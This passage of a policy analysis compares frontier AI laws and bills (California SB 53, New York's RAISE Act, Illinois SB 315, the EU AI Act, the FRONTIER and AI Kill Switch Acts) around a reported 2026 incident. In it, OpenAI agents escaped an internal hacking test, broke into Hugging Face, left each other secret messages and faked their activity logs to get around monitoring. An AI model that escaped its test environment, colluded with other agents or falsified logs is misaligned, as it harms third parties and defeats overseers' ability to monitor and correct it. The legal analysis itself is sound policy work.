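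Supporters of existing law can cite this as proof that a president does not need a new statute to stop a dangerous model. But it also shows why companies might prefer a statute, which could say what evidence justifies a suspension, how long it may last and who hears an appeal. Here the government and Anthropic settled those questions in private, three months after the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk in a separate dispute. The earlier dispute doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, but a written standard would have made that easier to check.

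OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related complaint after his company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The same power would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. A rule about which foreigners may use a model does not require an American company to test it safely.

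### Two readings of the same year

People who think existing law is enough can point to how quickly California responded. Bonta could investigate without a new statute, even though no legislator had this kind of accident in mind when the two laws were written. He also found claims that don't depend on a large loss or a customer complaint. If he wins, OpenAI may have to change how it tests models. Few new regulators could have been ready to do as much within four months.

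The other reading is that Bonta could bring his claims this soon only because the agents attacked a company that noticed, understood the attack and told the public. If they had quietly altered a hospital's dosing software instead, he could have brought much the same claims, but perhaps not until years after the first deaths. Even in this case, he says he doesn't know the full number of incidents, and he may wait a long time for a judgment.

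These facts are stronger evidence against relying on lawsuits to prevent harm than against using them to establish responsibility. They also support a duty to monitor internal tests and report escapes more than they support a license for releasing models. A license would not have covered this model, because OpenAI had not released it, but the duty would have applied weeks before the attack, when, according to the state, the first signs appeared.

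## What the first dedicated AI laws require and what they have done

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on catastrophic AI risk, Senate Bill 53, but the state's attorney general sued under two much older laws. SB 53 was probably little help to him because it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report certain kinds of incident, and state officials decided that this incident did not qualify.

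### Four laws compared

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely, whereas the EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more power.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit January 2028 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Much as in California |
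| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
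| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Can anyone order a model withheld? | Yes, the European Commission | No | No, but a large developer may not operate without a filed statement | No |

The American laws work mostly by holding a company to its own promises. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer's safety plan must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it has not released. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable danger. A developer that promises strict tests can be fined for skipping one, but a competitor with a vaguer plan might skip the same test without breaking the law, so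 companies have some reason to promise less.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the attorney general without losing their jobs, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation.

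New York's version has no whistleblower protection of its own but adds a registration system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay its costs. Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. But the audits and the safety plans they are supposed to check begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

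The European duties are broader. Developers of the most capable models must test them by trying to make them misbehave and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft, and an open license does not exempt them (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta refused in 2025 but still has to obey the law.

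The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Developers still do not need a license or other prior approval to release a model.

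The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the European maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with $20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined $600 million, three times the $200 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of the same turnover, and the state would have to prove 200 violations before the fines matched the cost of the precaution.

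### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut the models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Mission Local reports, and he vetoed the bill that September.

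In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The worry was reasonable, since smaller specialized models can also be dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models, so this objection can't fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 53 required much less of the companies, and the industry had fought hard against SB 1047.

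Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July breach. He may be right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach increased that risk. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach, because the duty to hire auditors would have begun only in January 2026 and the first yearly audit might not have been finished by July.

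### Private verifiers and auditors

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the assessors themselves.

SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would restrict their financial ties to the companies they audit. It would also give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither text requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

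Private verifiers could pay specialists more than a state agency can, and they could update their standards without waiting for the legislature. But their income would come from the companies they certify, so a lenient verifier might attract more customers. The Boeing employees who approved designs on the aviation regulator's behalf had a similar conflict of interest. AB 1405's independence rules address part of this problem.

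In the railway station case, the legal defense that SB 813 attaches to certification could have weakened the widow's claim, even though the company knew about the flaw. That trade-off makes sense only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of her lawsuit would have.

### Did anyone have to report the July breach?

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and it recognizes four kinds:

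- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.

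The breach does not fit the first three because, although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The fourth kind is a closer call than his answer suggests, because it doesn't require an injury. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that it applies to the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

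The remaining issue is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it covers deception by agents that were trying to cheat on a test. In practice the developer makes that judgment first, since the state learns of most incidents only if a company reports them. METR published its findings about two weeks after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about the logs.

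If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Counting from July 21, when the company made its role public, the deadline would have been August 5.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and they would have changed little. Both require a report within 72 hours, which here would have meant by July 24. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours start once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. But New York copied all four of California's definitions, and Illinois used the same wording about death and injury, so this event would not have counted as an incident and the shorter deadline would not have applied.

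Europe's rules probably did cover the breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and the breach may not qualify as that. But the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires a first report within five days. OpenAI had signed the code, so by the same count it would have had until July 26 to report.

The European duties apply to models on the EU market, but one of the models involved in the breach was an unreleased prototype. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in Europe. The Commission's power to fine began on August 2, after the breach, though it could still demand information about it or test the models itself. Incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one.

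Other parts of California's SB 53 might still apply. If OpenAI failed to follow its published safety plan while testing these agents, it could owe up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 adds to existing law instead of replacing it, so a breach of the plan might also count as an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to issue an injunction.

### Near misses

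A law that requires reports only when someone is injured can miss some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's most capable model, it could remove the safeguards and use the model however it liked, but SB 53 would not require a report if nobody had been hurt. The law would also not require a report if an escaped agent changed the doses in a hospital's software and a nurse noticed before treating anyone.

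Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. If developers had 80 losses of control a year, the figure California attributes to OpenAI's testing, and one in 1,000 injured somebody, a state that received reports only of injuries would wait 12.5 years on average for its first one. Reports of the other 999 cases could have shown which safeguards were failing.

The legislature chose this threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader and cover a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company has no duty to report.

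A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is a case for a high reporting threshold, because a small office could easily miss one serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. That is a good reason to leave out minor faults, but not the theft of a frontier model or a break-in at another company.

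In August, OpenAI proposed broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* is more careful than reports that called this a complete reversal. It notes that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonized rules without naming SB 53. The bill OpenAI's executives had openly opposed was SB 1047. A federal bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace* would also count some incidents that harm nobody.

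### The record so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, far too short a time to show whether it prevents catastrophes. Its record so far can show at most whether the public and the government know more than they did before, and whether companies behave differently.

Developers have published safety plans, but the major ones were already doing so before they were required to. In SB 53's findings, the legislature called such plans an established industry practice but said that not all companies reported consistently. Developers can now be penalized for breaking their plans. Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework for the California law, alongside its better-known voluntary policy. This is legal, and it means a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

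The best-known complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was largely about how to interpret the plan. A regulator that enforces promises written by the company will probably face many such disputes.

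Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. The number of reports it has received is not public and may be zero.

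In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 seems to confuse the two sets, because it describes the replies from more than 30 companies as being about safety.

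A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules, and California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The European law has at least made some companies answer a regulator's questions about safety, but it is not yet known whether the answers led any company to change a model.

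*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats gathering evidence as the law's main purpose. The law lets companies manage the risk and disclose how they do it, while the state checks their claims. The companies' part of this arrangement is working, but the state has barely begun checking. The report says California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

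### Promises

Voluntary commitments can go further than the law, but a company can withdraw them. Anthropic had long pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

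Anthropic's new condition is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers, and the danger remains if its competitors continue. The same reasoning supports a rule that binds all of them, since each company could then stop without falling behind the others. Such a rule would not solve the problem of competitors in other countries.

Promises and public pressure sometimes change behavior. After the July breach, OpenAI paused some of its training, although no law required it to, and let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. An auditor with legal authority could have asked about the safeguards and the response.

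The White House Accord of September 2026 is the broadest promise so far. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promised external auditor goes further than California's law and could be in place before Illinois's audits begin in 2028. But nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". A state could perhaps sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers it was following the accord, but a company that openly withdrew would face no penalty.

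### Too heavy or too weak

The July breach harmed almost no one, so critics can still object that these laws make developers pay for protection against speculative harm. Developers must also file separately under each state's law. The drafters limited this problem by copying from one another's laws and by letting California and New York accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if Congress or an agency writes one.

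There are few good estimates of what the frontier rules cost. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. Those figures are for products such as hiring software, not frontier models.

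Suppose, as a rough illustration, that compliance in the United States costs each large developer $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. If eight companies were covered, the total would be $80 million a year. By the break-even formula from earlier, a law that removed 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth that cost if the disaster's yearly chance exceeded 0.8%. If the law removed 10% of the risk, the break-even chance would fall to 0.08%.

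On these assumptions the expense is modest, and the more serious doubt is whether the laws remove even 1% of the risk. Information prevents harm only if someone can act on it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If an engineer warned the state that a model was dangerous and officials believed the warning, they could still lack any authority under SB 53 to stop the model's release.

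## Regulatory design: who is covered, what is required and who can stop a model

Four proposals from 2026 would let officials or a judge stop a dangerous model, a power that California's SB 53 does not clearly grant. Two are bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The others are the draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress and a set of recommendations that California published on November 18. None had become law by early December. The proposals also address which companies to cover and what to require of them before any emergency.

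### Uses, models or companies

The EU's high-risk rules regulate uses of AI. They leave developers fairly free to experiment but put duties on products for purposes such as hiring or running a power grid. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this can be more burdensome than regulating models, because it discourages ordinary businesses from adopting AI. Use-based rules also don't cover harm that occurs before a product has any users, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while no customer was using them.

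The American state laws first define which models they cover, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but it is not always clear which operations count. Developers often train on text generated by another model, and the computing used to generate that text may or may not count. It is also unclear how to count training runs that crash and restart, or learning that continues after release, as it may in future models. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not the other.

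The amount of computing used to train a model is also a rough proxy for its danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type do better when they use more computing on each answer, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computing.

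Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative is to cover large companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The rules could then apply to everything such a firm does, including internal tests and protection against sabotage by its own staff. This approach fits the July breach well, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous specialized program or anyone who downloads a powerful model and strips out the safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that narrow systems may need other rules.

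The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a computing threshold with company size. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has basic duties. Heavier duties apply if, over three years, the developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest duties apply at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

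A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion last year on a very capable model but has never sold anything would avoid the heavier duties under both the FRONTIER Act and California's law, because both also require revenue. Anthropic's policy framework, on which the company based its draft, would cover the laboratory. Baker Botts describes the framework's test as either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. That seems the better rule, since a model can escape during testing even if it is never sold.

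The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer match today's 10^26-operation model with a quarter of the computing, the law would not cover the new model even though it would be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act instead requires the Department of Homeland Security to revise its definitions every year. That is more flexible, but it gives officials a lot of power to decide whom they regulate.

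Size thresholds also affect competition. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suspects large AI companies of "moat digging", or supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That answers the concern well for startups, but less well for a mid-sized challenger about to cross the $1 billion threshold. If such challengers held their spending just below the threshold, or if compliance took a much larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's, the suspicion would look justified. Incumbents might also use their influence to get weak rules instead of expensive ones, and exempting startups wouldn't prevent that.

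### What companies must do

Disclosure is the least burdensome duty, and it leaves the company to set its own standard. An auditor can then check whether the company followed its published plan, but an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass a company that followed a worthless plan.

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Developers in the middle tier would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The bill treats precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

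A developer could meet that standard while refusing a precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the benefits are 20 times larger and the developer seems to pass. It would pass even if it had refused the $200 million precaution from the earlier example, although a court in a negligence case would probably call that careless. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

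The verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is enough. The bill sets no explicit penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the department's rules might add one. The government would still learn of the disagreement, which it has no reliable way of doing now.

A safety case requires the developer to argue that its model is safe and support each step of the argument, rather than pass a fixed list of tests. The developer might claim that its model gives beginners no real help with making a virus, and cite a laboratory trial, attempts to break its filters and records of how quickly its staff catch misuse. The regulator then looks for the weakest step, such as a trial with too few participants. This approach suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in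 advance. But it depends on the regulator being able to find the flaws in a well-written argument, which the aviation regulator's engineers failed to do with the 737 MAX.

Under licensing, a developer needs approval before it releases a model. The case for licensing is strongest when a release can't be undone, as with published model weights. But licensing also delays every harmless model. None of the four proposals clearly requires approval for each release. California's comes closest, because the state would set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

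A far stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to access secured systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the definition might cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

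### Who chooses the auditor

Rif Saurous of METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the July breach, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories (CalMatters). The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That would prevent developers from paying directly for a favorable result, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report could still lose next year's contract.

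The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and had some readings checked again. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their plants then cut their pollution.

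The experiment changed several things together, so it can't isolate the effect of who appoints the auditor. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than verifying a judgment about catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to adopt the suggestion by California's expert panel that state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Companies could still pay for the evaluations through a common fund.

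The FRONTIER Act relies on the verifier's license instead. The Commerce Department must revoke it if models the verifier assessed turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Injured people could hardly ever sue the verifier, because they would have to prove willful misconduct. The license is therefore the main thing a careless verifier could lose, and it might keep it for decades if no disaster exposed its mistakes. The bill partly addresses this by letting the department order a new assessment at any time to check the verifier's findings.

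Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies instead. Developers could choose to submit to one, and in return would gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 offers a similar trade-off.

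Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but they work only if the government can recognize a bad certifier. California will face the same difficulty, since Governor Newsom has signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the measures on private verifiers and AI auditors, and told agencies to implement them quickly. Having officials repeat a sample of private evaluations would be one way to test their expertise. If they couldn't, that would weaken the case for a central regulator, but also the case for relying on private bodies, since nobody in government could supervise them.

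### Who can stop a model

| | Who decides | What must happen first | Review | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The judge rules before any suspension | Not public |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk on the same scale | Hearing inside the department, then a federal court | Up to $10 million a day; prison for willful violations |
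| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident, such as a loss of control | Reconsideration within days, then a federal court | Up to $20 million a day |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company won't act | Not yet written | Not yet written |

Anthropic's draft bill is private, and most public knowledge of it comes from Politico's reporting. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that Commerce officials could not act alone even if they were sure of the danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

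Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order and justify it afterward. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait.

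Whether to ask a judge before shutting down a model depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose a shutdown costs users $100 million a day, and the model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster in the next 30 days, with the risk spread evenly over that period. The expected loss is $10 billion. If a judge needs three days to decide, about $1 billion of that loss falls within the wait, while a three-day shutdown costs $300 million, so it is better to act first. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss during the wait is only about $100 million, so it is better to ask the judge first.

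A fast order therefore makes sense for serious warnings if a court can review it soon. But under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could lose 45 days of business with no hearing outside the department that issued the order, and its users would lose $4.5 billion in benefits in this example.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which the government could use only after an incident. Incidents would include events short of a disaster, such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count, a much lower threshold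 than the others use.

The bill might nevertheless have missed the July breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The bill also applies to systems a company offers to others, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both problems.

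Neither argument is quite conclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack (Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)), so the argument about unreleased models may not fully protect OpenAI. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and agents that have reached the internet are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

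The gap probably exists because the bill was drafted before the breach became public. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced the bill on July 23. Adding one sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a system leaves its test environment would close the gap.

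The FRONTIER Act would have done better at informing the government. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is injured, and requires a report within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and that reading seems right. But the Secretary could have ordered the agents stopped only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

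Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also limit the government. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks. LawAI, the website of the Institute for Law & AI, described the result as a "de facto licensing regime" and called for a federal statute. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still cite a different reason, such as espionage, so the act would not rule out a repeat of the June restrictions.

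California's panel would let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on both issues, and legislators could introduce bills starting December 7 (CalMatters).

The panel's most unusual idea is a power to limit the use of AI to design AI. The Governor of California describes the danger as a model that can design its own successor without human input. A limit is hard to draft, because a company could avoid a rule that applied only when no human was involved by having an employee approve each step, while a rule that applied whenever AI helped would cover ordinary coding tools. The panel also recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Disclosure is a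 more sensible place to start, because nobody outside the companies knows how fast the practice is growing.

### What a stop order can't reach

A kill switch can shut down a model running on its developer's computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded or that a foreign government has stolen.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and worry that a society that relies on control will be unprepared when control fails. They would put more effort into defenses outside the model, such as fixing software flaws and preparing for pandemics. Those defenses also help against attackers who don't use AI.

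The argument is persuasive about where to spend money, but less persuasive as a reason to do nothing about models. Suppose a freely downloadable model can match the best closed model after six months, so that controls on the closed model give defenders six months to prepare. The controls prevent a lot of harm if hospitals can repair the flaws the new model can find in four months, but mostly postpone it if repairs take two years. Researchers could measure both how long free models take to catch up and how long defenders need. The result may differ between computer attacks and pandemics, since a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch.

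Openly released models raise a fairness problem too. Their developers usually can't monitor users or prevent them from removing the safeguards, so a rule requiring either would in effect ban these models. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweigh the added risk for now, but accepts that this could change. The FRONTIER Act takes a moderate approach by treating the release of weights as a major change to a model, so the developer must publish a new risk assessment by the time of release. A laboratory trial could help decide whether this requirement is enough by comparing beginners who use a downloaded model without safeguards to beginners who have only the internet.

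Opponents also warn that strict rules will drive developers abroad. Moving the headquarters would achieve little under the FRONTIER Act, which covers any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. A company that moved to Singapore would still have to comply if it sold to Americans. The warning is more plausible for a laboratory with no customers, which could do its riskiest tests wherever the rules were weakest. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August, so the warning can now be tested in Europe. It would be evidence for the warning if developers withheld models from Europe or moved research teams out, but not if they only threatened to leave, since a company loses nothing by making threats while legislators are still deciding.

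### A federal floor or a ceiling

When Congress regulates something that states already regulate, it can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more. A ceiling means that states may not go further than Congress did.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from setting stricter rules on three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. California could not adopt the panel's 48-hour deadline, because the federal 72-hour deadline would apply everywhere. States would keep their general laws, so an attorney general could still sue a developer for deception or public nuisance. On a plain reading, states could also create a power to shut down models, since that is not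 one of the three subjects, but a court might find that it conflicted with the federal procedure.

Supporters of a federal ceiling want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. So far those rules differ little, since the three states copied much of each other's wording. The differences would become a real problem if two states imposed requirements that a company couldn't meet at the same time. A stricter deadline in one state only makes compliance more expensive. But companies may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere, and under a floor, California would then in effect set the rules for the whole country.

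Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate" (CNA). The two positions are compatible only if the draft is a strong law, and Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives reason to doubt that it is.

As a compromise, an earlier House draft, from June, would have ended its transparency and audit duties and its limits on the states after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). An expiry date would make mistakes in either the duties or the limits easier to undo.

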